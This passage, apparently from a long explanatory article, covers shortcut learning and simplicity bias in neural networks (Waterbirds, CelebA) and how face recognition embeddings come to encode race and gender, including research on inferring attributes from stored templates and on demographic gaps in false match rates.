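| Steps | Intended feature | Shortcut | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | all wrong |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.65 | all wrong |
| About 250 | 1.4 | 1.4 | about to become right |
| About 2.5 million | 11 | 1.1 | all right |

No image contradicts the intended feature, so its weight keeps growing, while the exceptions pull the shortcut's weight back down. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier proofs about linear models like this one. They show that if some weighting of the features separates the two categories perfectly, training moves ever closer to the weighting that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that weighting ignores the shortcut, but training approaches it so slowly that it takes millions of steps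 before the intended feature has even ten times the shortcut's influence.

Part of the delay comes from q, which falls from 0.5 to about 0.15 in the first ten steps for the images in which the shortcut is right. The model could learn the intended feature from any of these images, which make up 90% of the data, but they hardly affect the weights any more because the model already classifies them correctly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

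In networks with more layers, the delay can become permanent in practice. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two categories of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both the horizontal and vertical coordinates and learned a sensible curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard techniques against overfitting did not change this.

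### Simplicity bias

Shah and colleagues call the preference for easy features "simplicity bias". They count a feature as simple if one cut-off separates the categories, and as more complex if the categories alternate in bands and need several cut-offs. In their example, colour separates swans from bears with a simple rule that fails only on polar bears. Shape would work for nearly all of the animals but needs a more complicated rule.

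To find out which features a network used, researchers shuffled the values of one feature among the test examples. This breaks the feature's link with the label but leaves the other features unchanged. If the outputs stay the same, the network does not use that feature.

In one test, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph below. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photographs didn't change their outputs, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have learned from the photographs, since one network reached 95.4% accuracy using them alone.

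Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it allowed only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Six networks relied only on the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, more than the simple feature allows, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions to it. After the researchers removed the simple feature, networks of the same sizes learned the complex features from the same amount of data and reached 100%.

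These datasets are artificial, and the researchers only conjecture that the extreme version of the bias extends to real ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined features more generally and proved that the bias occurs in networks with one hidden layer. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can also disadvantage a group without any obvious shortcut, merely because that group's examples are more complex for the model than another's, even if the dataset contains equal numbers of both.

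### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how often it is right, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In the two-feature model, the shortcut's predictivity is 90% and its availability comes from its size.

Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could vary how well a feature predicted the label and how available it was to the network. The intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so no more often. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values by a larger number. Even an ideal classifier makes some use of the weaker of two correlated features, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would. Networks relied too much on the shortcut when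 it was more available and equally predictive. When it was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. This excess reliance grew as the researchers added layers.

They also analysed a very wide two-layer network mathematically, with some approximations. If the network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, it is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. The network can therefore be more sensitive to a less predictive feature if that feature's scale is large enough. A purely linear network showed no such preference. That matches the end of training in the two-feature model, where the shortcut loses its influence, but not the early steps.

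In pictures, a large object is more available than a small one. The researchers drew a circle and a smaller square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the circle's colour even when it was the less reliable cue. This may explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. A network recognised birds against misleading backgrounds more accurately when the backgrounds were smaller or had no colour.

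The team also trained networks to predict CelebA's "attractive" label and varied how closely smiling matched that label. The closer the match, the less accurate the networks were on faces where smiling suggested the wrong label. Their accuracy fell much more than an ideal classifier's would have, so they were partly relying on smiles to predict attractiveness.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label may be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used a different measure of availability and found that availability increased with correlation. The measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

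### Waterbirds and blond men

Waterbirds has become a standard test for shortcuts in image classifiers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but in the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land.

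The second test uses the celebrity photographs in CelebA. The network has to decide whether a person's hair is blond, and the possible shortcut is gender, which the dataset records as male or not male. About 24% of the women in the training images are blond, but only 2% of the men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
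| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

The main result is the worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy in whichever of the four groups it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18 already trained on other images, and trained it further in the usual way, to lower the average loss. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, weighted to match the proportions in the training data, and 94.8% on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. The network labelled at least 99.9% of the training images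 in every group correctly, so it had learned the labels of the exceptions without learning to recognise new ones reliably.

When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was only 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA. Full training took 300 and 50 passes, respectively. The two-feature model also learns the shortcut first and improves on the exceptions much later. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on waterbirds on land, so the fully trained network must have used the birds as well.

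A network trained on CelebA can have poor accuracy on blond men even if it looks at hair as well as gender. When hair colour is hard to judge, for example because of the lighting, a classifier that has learned how often men and women are blond in its training data will lean towards "not blond" more for a man than for a woman. The 41% accuracy on blond men is also uncertain, because the test set has only 180 of them and chance can easily move the figure by several points in either direction.

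Recent results for ordinary training are similar. Mehta (2025) reports in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* that ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.3% on Waterbirds, and 95.6% and 47.2% on CelebA. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on ever smaller random samples of Waterbirds, and average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the training data would contain only five or six waterbirds on land.

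Methods that reduce the use of shortcuts can raise these scores considerably even when the embedding still encodes the shortcut. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, tested a hair-colour network trained with one such method, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. They then froze the network and replaced its last step with a new one trained on the original skewed data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% they report for ordinary training. A probe predicted the gender label from the embeddings with 92.5% accuracy, so the network still encoded gender. As Deng and colleagues stress, neither finding proves that the original last step used gender.

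### Do larger or pretrained models rely less on shortcuts?

Larger networks usually have better average accuracy, but in one common setting they did worse on the exceptions, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of different widths to classify hair colour, and gave rare groups extra weight in the loss so that all four groups counted equally. The worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and above 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training image, although the wider networks had a lower average error. On Waterbirds, with a different kind of model, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for the models that fitted all the training images.

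The researchers argue that large models tend towards solutions that require less memorising. In Waterbirds, the background gives the wrong answer for 240 of the 4,795 training images. A small model cannot memorise all of these exceptions, and because they carry extra weight, it has to learn something about birds. A large model can use the background for most images and memorise the rest. In simulations, the harm from larger model size disappeared when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. It also disappeared when the exceptions were as common as the other examples, and large models then did better than small ones.

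The larger networks lost the benefit of giving rare groups extra weight. Without that weight, worst-group error was high at every size, so the result does not mean that size makes ordinary training worse. The experiments by Hall and colleagues with inverted colours point in a similar direction, since networks above a certain size amplified bias more.

Researchers also disagree about pretraining, in which a network learns first from a large general collection of data and then from the examples for its task. One argument for it is that a pretrained network already has good features for birds or hair, which makes the intended feature more available. Mehta's results give this some support. Retraining only the last step of an ordinary network on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 75.2% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA. Much of the needed information was evidently already in the embeddings,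 and the original last step had given it too little weight.

However, the ResNet-50 networks that did so badly on waterbirds on land and on blond men had been pretrained. Hermann and colleagues also found that backgrounds influenced pretrained networks. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that datasets larger by orders of magnitude still contain shortcuts, and that pretraining had not solved the problem for the language models BERT and GPT-2. In one test of reasoning, BERT did better than chance just by detecting words such as "not".

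Most of this evidence comes from networks that are tiny by the standards of 2026. Newer systems have learned from far more varied images, which should include more cows on beaches and more blond men. But Hirota and colleagues' tests show that the surroundings in an image still affect at least some of these systems. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary only the size or only the pretraining of current models and count errors on exceptions like these separately.

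## How face recognition networks come to encode race and gender

Hardly any of the men in the hair-colour networks' training data were blond, so picking up gender helped those networks predict hair colour. Face recognition networks encode gender and race without any such link between group and label. Their training labels identify only the person in each photograph, yet probes can predict gender from the embeddings of widely used networks with more than 95% accuracy.

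### From photograph to similarity score

A face recognition system predicts whether two photographs show the same person. It can compare a face with one photograph, such as the one in a traveller's passport, or with a gallery of many people, as when police look for a suspect.

Software first finds the face in a photograph, rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, and crops away most of the rest. A neural network then turns this aligned image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding stored for a person is called a template. In the versions Terhörst and colleagues tested, a template has 128 numbers for FaceNet and 512 for ArcFace, two of the best-known networks.

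To compare two templates, many systems scale each to a length of 1, multiply the corresponding numbers and add up the products. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 for identical templates and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With templates of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The system reports a match if the similarity is above the decision threshold.

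The network has to work for people who were not in its training data, so it can't simply learn a list of names. The training method introduced with FaceNet uses three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. In simplified form, the loss is

loss = max(0, distance between the same person's templates − distance to the other person's template + margin)

Suppose two embeddings of one woman's face are 0.9 apart, a stranger's embedding is 1.0 from the first of them, and the margin is 0.2. The triplet loss is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.1, and gradient descent reduces it by changing the weights to bring the woman's embeddings closer together and move the stranger's farther away. ArcFace instead trains the network to classify each photograph by the person in it, with a loss function that adds a margin between people. Engineers remove the classification layer after training and keep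 the embeddings.

Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured the similarity between face embeddings on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of over 13,000 photographs of more than 5,000 people. For one version of ArcFace, the average was about 0.71 for photographs of the same person and about 0.00 for photographs of different people. Neither training method includes gender or race. Any arrangement of people in the embedding space would satisfy the loss, as long as different people were far enough apart.

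### Why identity determines gender

Datasets usually record one gender for each person. If a template reveals who somebody is, it therefore also settles that person's recorded gender. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, state this argument formally. Let R be the template, Y the person's identity and C the recorded attribute, such as gender. If R determines Y, and Y determines C, then R determines C:

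H(C | R) = 0

Here H(C | R) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about C that remains after R is known. With equal numbers of women and men, the uncertainty about gender is 1 bit before the template is seen. If the template makes one answer 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, and if it makes the answer certain, none remain.

A template R that identifies everybody perfectly also determines each person's gender C, so H(C | R), the uncertainty about gender once the template is known, is zero. If the template were independent of gender, H(C | R) would equal H(C), which is above zero whenever both genders occur. No template can therefore identify everybody perfectly and also be independent of gender, which is why removing gender information reduces recognition accuracy somewhat.

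Real templates sometimes fail to identify people. The argument then becomes an inequality:

H(C | R) ≤ H(Y | R)

Uncertainty about a person's gender can never exceed uncertainty about their identity, because anyone who knew the identity would also know the gender. It is often much smaller. For example, if a face template could belong to either of two sisters, the person's gender is known even though her identity is uncertain.

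The argument depends on each person having one fixed label. It does not apply to people who report different races on different forms, or to datasets whose annotators label each photograph separately. It also cannot explain why a template would reveal a hat or glasses, which a person may wear in one photograph and not in another.

More importantly, the argument does not show that gender is easy to read from a template. Suppose a company gives each customer a random ten-digit number. The number determines the customer and therefore the customer's gender, but only someone with the customer list can look it up. A probe trained to predict gender from half of the numbers would do no better than guessing on the other half. A network could in principle give people equally arbitrary templates, and the equation would still hold. Whether a probe can predict the gender of people it has never seen depends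 on how the network arranges its templates.

Face recognition scores depend more on race and gender than iris recognition scores do. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) compared five commercial face recognition algorithms and one commercial iris algorithm on 333 volunteers, who reported their own race and gender. All five face algorithms gave higher similarity scores to two different people if they shared a race and gender, which makes false matches within a group more likely. The iris algorithm did not. The comparison covered only volunteers who identified as Black or white, because there were few others.

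The researchers then averaged the scores for every pair of volunteers and broke the resulting table into 333 patterns of variation. An average of 14 patterns sorted the volunteers by race and gender for the face algorithms, compared with only one for the iris algorithm, which was fewer than the about three expected by chance. Grouping by race and gender accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the iris scores and 10% of the variation in the face scores (range 6% to 14%), so most of what the face algorithms measured was unrelated to race or gender.

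Manufacturers keep these algorithms secret, so Howard and colleagues could examine only the scores. A probe trained on the iris templates might still have found information about race or gender. But the contrast between the face and iris results fits what is known about how these features vary. Iris texture forms largely by chance during development and differs even between one person's two eyes. Nose width helps identify a person and also differs on average between women and men and between people of different ancestry.

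### Why training sorts faces by group

A face recognition network needs features that differ between people but stay the same across one person's photographs. Suppose half the people in the training data are women. Two people picked at random differ in gender half the time, so a feature that tracks gender helps separate half of all pairs. With four racial groups of equal size, a feature that tracks race helps with three quarters of the pairs. If race and gender are unrelated in the data, the two features together help with seven eighths.

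A face recognition network can encode race and gender without moving photographs of the same person further apart in its representation. Smiling is nearly useless for recognition because people smile in some pictures and not in others, so encoding it would separate photographs of the same person.

By this reasoning, any lasting trait that half of the population has at random would be as useful as gender. Gender is probably more "available," in Hermann and colleagues' term, because it affects the jaw, the brows, the hair and much else, so a network can pick it up from almost any part of the picture. It is debatable whether gender counts as a shortcut here, since nobody asked the network to use it, but a difference in recorded gender does mean that two faces belong to different people.

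Leroy and colleagues tested whether lasting traits shape the templates more than passing ones. They used photographs of 1,965 people from CelebA, about 30 of each person, with the dataset's 40 yes/no labels. For each label, they calculated how much it varied between photographs of the same person. "Male" and "bald" varied little, while "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" varied a lot. They then compared the distances between templates of different people who shared a label with the distances between templates of people who did not.

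The less a label varied within a person, the more it affected these distances, with a rank correlation between −0.57 and −0.66 in all five networks tested. Identity splits the templates into wholly separate clusters, but no attribute did, so the regions for women and men overlap. The correlation is what one would expect if the templates were arranged this way because the attributes are useful for recognition, but it does not prove that they were.

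Training can also reduce how much a network's embeddings reveal about gender. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) followed two networks through training and estimated how much their embeddings revealed about sex, age and yaw, the angle by which a head turns to the side. All three estimates fell during training, with yaw falling fastest, then sex, then age. At the end, the embeddings revealed most about age and least about yaw.

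This makes sense if an untrained network preserves much of the information in a picture and training discards whatever doesn't help identify people. Yaw changes between photographs of the same person, so discarding it helps. Sex doesn't change, but knowing it doesn't help tell two women apart, so further improvement has to come from finer details. The results therefore suggest that training for identity preserves more of the information about sex than about pose, rather than creating the information about sex. The sex and age labels in this experiment came from another network, whose mistakes affect the estimates.

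Features learned for identifying people are close to those needed to classify gender. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, predicted face attributes from the hidden layers of networks trained only to identify people. Their accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of networks trained to predict the attributes directly.

In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) retrained two existing networks to classify gender. VGG-Face, which had learned to identify people, reached 98.6% accuracy. AlexNet, which had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 kinds of object, reached 89.3%. The networks also differ in design, so the training task may not explain the whole gap.

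Song and colleagues also tested which parts of the face VGG-Face used to classify gender. They took a face halfway between the average man and the average woman, covered it with 20,000 different patterns of faint noise, and recorded whether the network classified each version as male or female. Subtracting the average "male" noise from the average "female" noise gave a map of the cues that influenced its classification, mainly around the eyes, nose and mouth. The same procedure with 16 people produced a similar map, with a correlation of 0.73, while AlexNet's map had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. A network with VGG-Face's design but trained on objects also produced a map unlike the human one, so the training task mattered more than the design for these cues.

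### Where in the network racial groups separate

If a network separates faces by race because this helps it tell people apart, the separation should be clearest in the layers that also separate individuals. Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, using VGG-Face, a network trained on more than 2.6 million photographs of about 2,600 people. VGG-Face has 13 convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each output can depend on the whole face.

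The researchers gave the network 540 photographs of men, 180 each of Asian, Black and white faces. At every layer, they correlated the network's internal values for each pair of photographs and checked whether these correlations were higher for men of the same race than for men of different races. The table gives the t-statistic, the size of this difference relative to its statistical uncertainty.

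| Layer | Asian faces | Black faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolutional) | 53.7 | 31.0 | 34.3 |
| 8 (convolutional) | −3.8 | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| 13 (convolutional) | 63.1 | 74.5 | 105.9 |
| 14 (fully connected) | 185.2 | 177.9 | 120.3 |
| 15 (fully connected) | 200.9 | 129.3 | 94.4 |
| 16 (fully connected) | 171.6 | 177.7 | 158.9 |

The groups differ somewhat in the first layer, probably because of skin tone, brightness and other simple properties of the pictures. For Asian faces, the difference disappears in the middle of the network and returns much more strongly in the fully connected layers near the end. These layers also best distinguish photographs of the same man from photographs of different men, with a peak in layer 15.

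So race and identity become separable at roughly the same place in the network, as the learning argument predicts. This evidence comes from one network and one set of male faces. The t-statistic measures how reliably the groups differ, which is not quite the same as how accurately a probe could sort new faces.

The human brain shows a related pattern. Wang and colleagues scanned 28 East Asian and 29 white volunteers while they looked at the same faces. Faces of the same race produced more similar activity patterns than faces of different races in all four face-sensitive regions they studied. The effect was largest in the occipital face area, which handles an early stage of face perception, whereas in VGG-Face it was largest in the final layers.

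### What probes find in templates

Terhörst and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of what templates contain. They trained a neural network to predict 113 attributes, 40 labelled in CelebA and 73 in LFW, from FaceNet and ArcFace templates. They used about 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing, with no person in both parts. A high score therefore means that the network can predict the attribute for people it was not trained on, which H(C | R) = 0 does not guarantee.

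The figures below are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset and label | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| CelebA, eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| CelebA, wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| CelebA, pointy nose | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| LFW, male | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| LFW, Asian | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| LFW, white | 97.4% | 73.6% |
| LFW, Black | 95.3% | 63.2% |
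| LFW, Indian | 85.2% | 50.2% |

The probe could predict 39 of the 113 attributes with more than 90% accuracy. It passed 90% on another 35 when the researchers counted only the most confident half of its answers. To their surprise, hairstyles, beards and accessories were easier to predict than the shape of the nose or mouth, although a good recogniser should ignore accessories such as hats. So a template can hold information that does little for recognition. Some of these results overlap. Nearly everybody with lipstick in CelebA is also labelled "female", so a probe that detects gender can predict lipstick fairly well. Vague labels such as "pointy nose" may also be hard to predict because annotators applied them inconsistently.

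The race labels in LFW come from an older classifier that scored every photograph for each attribute. Terhörst and colleagues inspected samples by eye, chose an upper and a lower cut-off beyond which the labels looked reliable, and discarded the photographs in between. This removed 51.7% of the labels. The results for race therefore describe faces with clearly high or low scores, and accuracy on other faces would probably be lower.

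ArcFace's templates may contain more information about race than its low figures for race suggest. Its figure for gender fell from 98.4% on CelebA to 83.9% on LFW, although the network was the same. LFW is much smaller than CelebA, and the researchers had discarded many of its labels. They suspected that ArcFace's margin rule makes attributes harder for a probe to learn, and expected better results with more data.

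Öztürk and colleagues later studied a different version of ArcFace. They trained several kinds of probe on its templates of images from VGGFace2, a dataset with 3.1 million training images, and tested the probes on people from other datasets. Before any attempt to remove the attributes from the templates, the best probe predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 96.0%. It predicted ethnicity (African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian) with 90.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. ArcFace templates can evidently encode race well, so the weak results on LFW were a poor guide to what they contain.

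In the same study, a linear probe, which only weights the numbers in a template and adds them up, predicted gender from ArcFace templates with 65.1% accuracy. A neural network with four hidden layers reached 95.8% on the same templates. The linear probe's result alone might have suggested that ArcFace barely encodes gender.

### What someone with the templates can infer

A company may delete its customers' photographs, keep only their templates, which are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, and never ask anyone's gender or race. Someone who steals or receives the templates can still infer both. An attacker who can run the same network needs only other people's photographs labeled by gender or race. The attacker turns these photographs into templates, trains a probe on them and applies it to the stolen templates. Öztürk and colleagues did essentially this in their test. They point out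 that European data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data.

An attacker can infer gender from a face template without training a probe. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) compared an unknown template with a labelled collection and predicted the person's gender by a vote among the most similar entries. This works because strangers with very similar templates usually share a gender. The predictions were up to about 90% accurate, even on templates that two privacy methods had altered to hide gender. For one of these methods, earlier tests with ordinary classifiers had found an accuracy of 50.2% on LFW, no better than guessing.

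Osorio-Roig and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's need to keep recognition accurate. Two photographs that scored above the decision threshold before the alteration must still do so afterwards. Some of those pairs show different people who look alike, and they tend to be of the same gender. The altered templates therefore keep much of the original pattern of similarities, which the attacker can use. However, the attacker needs access to the privacy method to alter the labelled collection in the same way.

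Some newer systems alter the face image or its features before recognition so that they never store an ordinary embedding. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) attacks these systems by training a second network to recover an approximate version of the original embedding from the protected data. Faces generated from the recovered embedding still show age, gender and race. Hiding one attribute also does little for privacy if an attacker can reconstruct the whole face, and Osorio-Roig and colleagues cite research that reconstructed faces from ordinary embeddings.

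As with the pneumonia alarms, most of the people a probe flags as members of a small group may not belong to it. Suppose a stolen database holds a million templates, 10,000 of them from members of one minority, and a probe correctly classifies 95% of members and 95% of everyone else. Only 16% of the people it flags will belong to the group. But someone who wants to find or exclude the group's members can still use the probe to narrow a million people down to 59,000, missing only 500 members.

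## Why face recognition errs more often for some groups

Error rates differ widely between groups, especially for false matches, in which the software mistakes two different people for the same person. Templates that reveal race and gender do not by themselves cause false matches, because a network can sort faces by these traits and still tell every person apart.

### Gender classifiers and face matchers

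Much of the public debate goes back to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs that guess whether a face is a woman's or a man's, a different task from face recognition. The study ran three commercial classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and by skin type on a six-step scale from dermatology. The classifiers got the gender of lighter-skinned men wrong at most 0.8% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

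Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, did much worse on the same group, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%.

These results do not show how often face recognition confuses one person with another. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, complain that such studies were widely cited against face recognition, though they had not tested it. A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a category that its makers fixed in advance, whereas a face matcher compares two templates and has no such categories.

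A matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that it accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of one person that it rejects. On a phone, a false non-match makes the owner try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect. A single "accuracy" figure combines both errors. Grother and colleagues found that most published reports considered only false non-matches.

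### What NIST measured

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race, and used only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

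False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and datasets, though this gap was smaller than the gap between races. Children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3.

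The algorithms varied widely. Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. A buyer therefore can't infer how one product behaves from the average across algorithms.

NIST has continued testing, and its *FRTE Demographics* compares algorithms with each one's threshold set to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, and compares strangers only within a group, because an impostor would usually resemble the victim in these respects. The table then compares the worst group's false match rate with the best group's. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading developers had changed by September 2026, but differences between groups persisted.

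NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example of searches through a large collection in which searches for East Asian women produced false hits about 200 times as often as searches for European women, and searches for West African women about 19 times as often. Other rates in the same table were no more than 3 times those of Eastern European women.

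Part of such a gap comes from the collection rather than the algorithm. A woman has more chances of a false hit if the collection holds more people like her, and NIST's collection contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false hits come from the searched woman's own group, dividing each group's raw figure by its size in the collection gives a rough rate per enrolled woman. This rate is about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women. East Asian and West African women look far apart in the raw figures mainly because the collection held nine times as many East Asian women.

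### How crowding leads to false matches

One explanation for these gaps is that a network places the templates of some groups closer together than those of others. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, studied this in VGG-Face. Of the 2,271 people in its training data whose photographs were still available, they classified 1,984 (about 87%) as white, 211 as Black and 52 as Asian.

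The researchers froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer, using photographs of 100 white, 100 Black and 100 Asian people. They then tested the network on other photographs of the same people. It identified them correctly 77.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.33% for random guessing. It identified white faces more accurately than Asian faces, by about half a standard deviation. The advantage over Black faces was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The new layer was trained on equal numbers of people from each group, so the gap most likely came from the frozen embeddings.

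In those embeddings, white faces were the most spread out and lay furthest from the average of all faces, while Black faces were the closest together. The further a face lay from the average, the more often the network identified it correctly, with a correlation of 0.58.

The make-up of the training data may explain the higher error rates for some groups. About 98% of the people in this dataset were not Asian, so features that track race would be enough to distinguish an Asian person from most of the others. Two people picked at random were both white 76% of the time and both Asian 0.05% of the time. The network therefore got almost no training in telling Asian faces apart, compared with a great deal for white faces.

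Tian and colleagues tested this by retraining the network on 304 white people, on 304 Asian people, or on 152 of each, and measuring its accuracy on people outside the training set. The network trained only on white people identified white faces better, by 0.56 standard deviations, and the one trained only on Asian people identified Asian faces better, by 0.38. With equal numbers, the gap was 0.16 and not statistically significant. The first two results also held with each of two other loss functions, including ArcFace's.

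This is good evidence that the composition of training data can produce and reverse a gap, because the researchers deliberately changed the composition. The evidence that equal numbers remove the gap is weaker, because with only 100 test people per group, the result is also compatible with a gap as large as the Asian-trained network's. The training sets were also tiny, whereas some current ones contain millions of people.

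Tian and colleagues measured how often the network picked the right person, not how often the similarity score between two strangers passed a threshold. A simple model connects the two. Suppose similarity scores between strangers in one group follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 is four standard deviations above the average, so about 3 comparisons in 100,000 produce a false match. If a second group is slightly more crowded, with an average of 0.06 and the same spread, the threshold is only 3.4 standard deviations above its average, and the rate rises to about 34 in 100,000.

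A shift that would be hard to see in a plot of the scores has made false matches more than ten times as common, because thresholds sit far out in the tail of the curve, where small shifts have large effects. This also explains why false match rates often differ between groups by factors of 10 or 100, while false non-match rates rarely do. False non-matches are usually much less extreme events.

In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely recent networks crowd face templates together. For each template, they calculated the density of its 128 nearest neighbours in a set of 54,000 people balanced by race and gender. The neighbourhoods were denser for non-Caucasian faces than for Caucasian ones, and for women than for men.

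The researchers then set a threshold at which 1 in 1,000 comparisons between Caucasian strangers gave a false match, and applied it to everyone in a test collection called Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). Across four networks, false matches were 6.7 to 8.8 times as common among African faces as among Caucasian faces, 4.8 to 7.7 times as common among Asian faces and 5.4 to 6.0 times as common among Indian faces.

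When Bultygov and colleagues adjusted each score for the crowding around the two templates, most of the gap disappeared. In the network with the most training data, the factor for African faces fell from 6.7 to 1.7. This supports the link between crowding and false matches, although the result partly reflects tuning of the number of neighbours used in the adjustment. When they tried far more or far fewer neighbours on two of the networks, the correction was much too weak or much too strong.

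### From one comparison to a search

A low false match rate can still cause many errors when software compares one photograph with a large collection. Suppose a gallery holds 10,000 people, the person in the photograph is not among them, and the false match rate is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Each comparison avoids a false match with a probability of 0.99999. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

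1 − 0.99999^10,000 = 0.095

or about 9.5%. For a group with a false match rate ten times higher, it is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 0.632

or about 63%. The expected number of false hits does rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, but some searches now produce several at once. How large the gap looks therefore depends on the size of the gallery:

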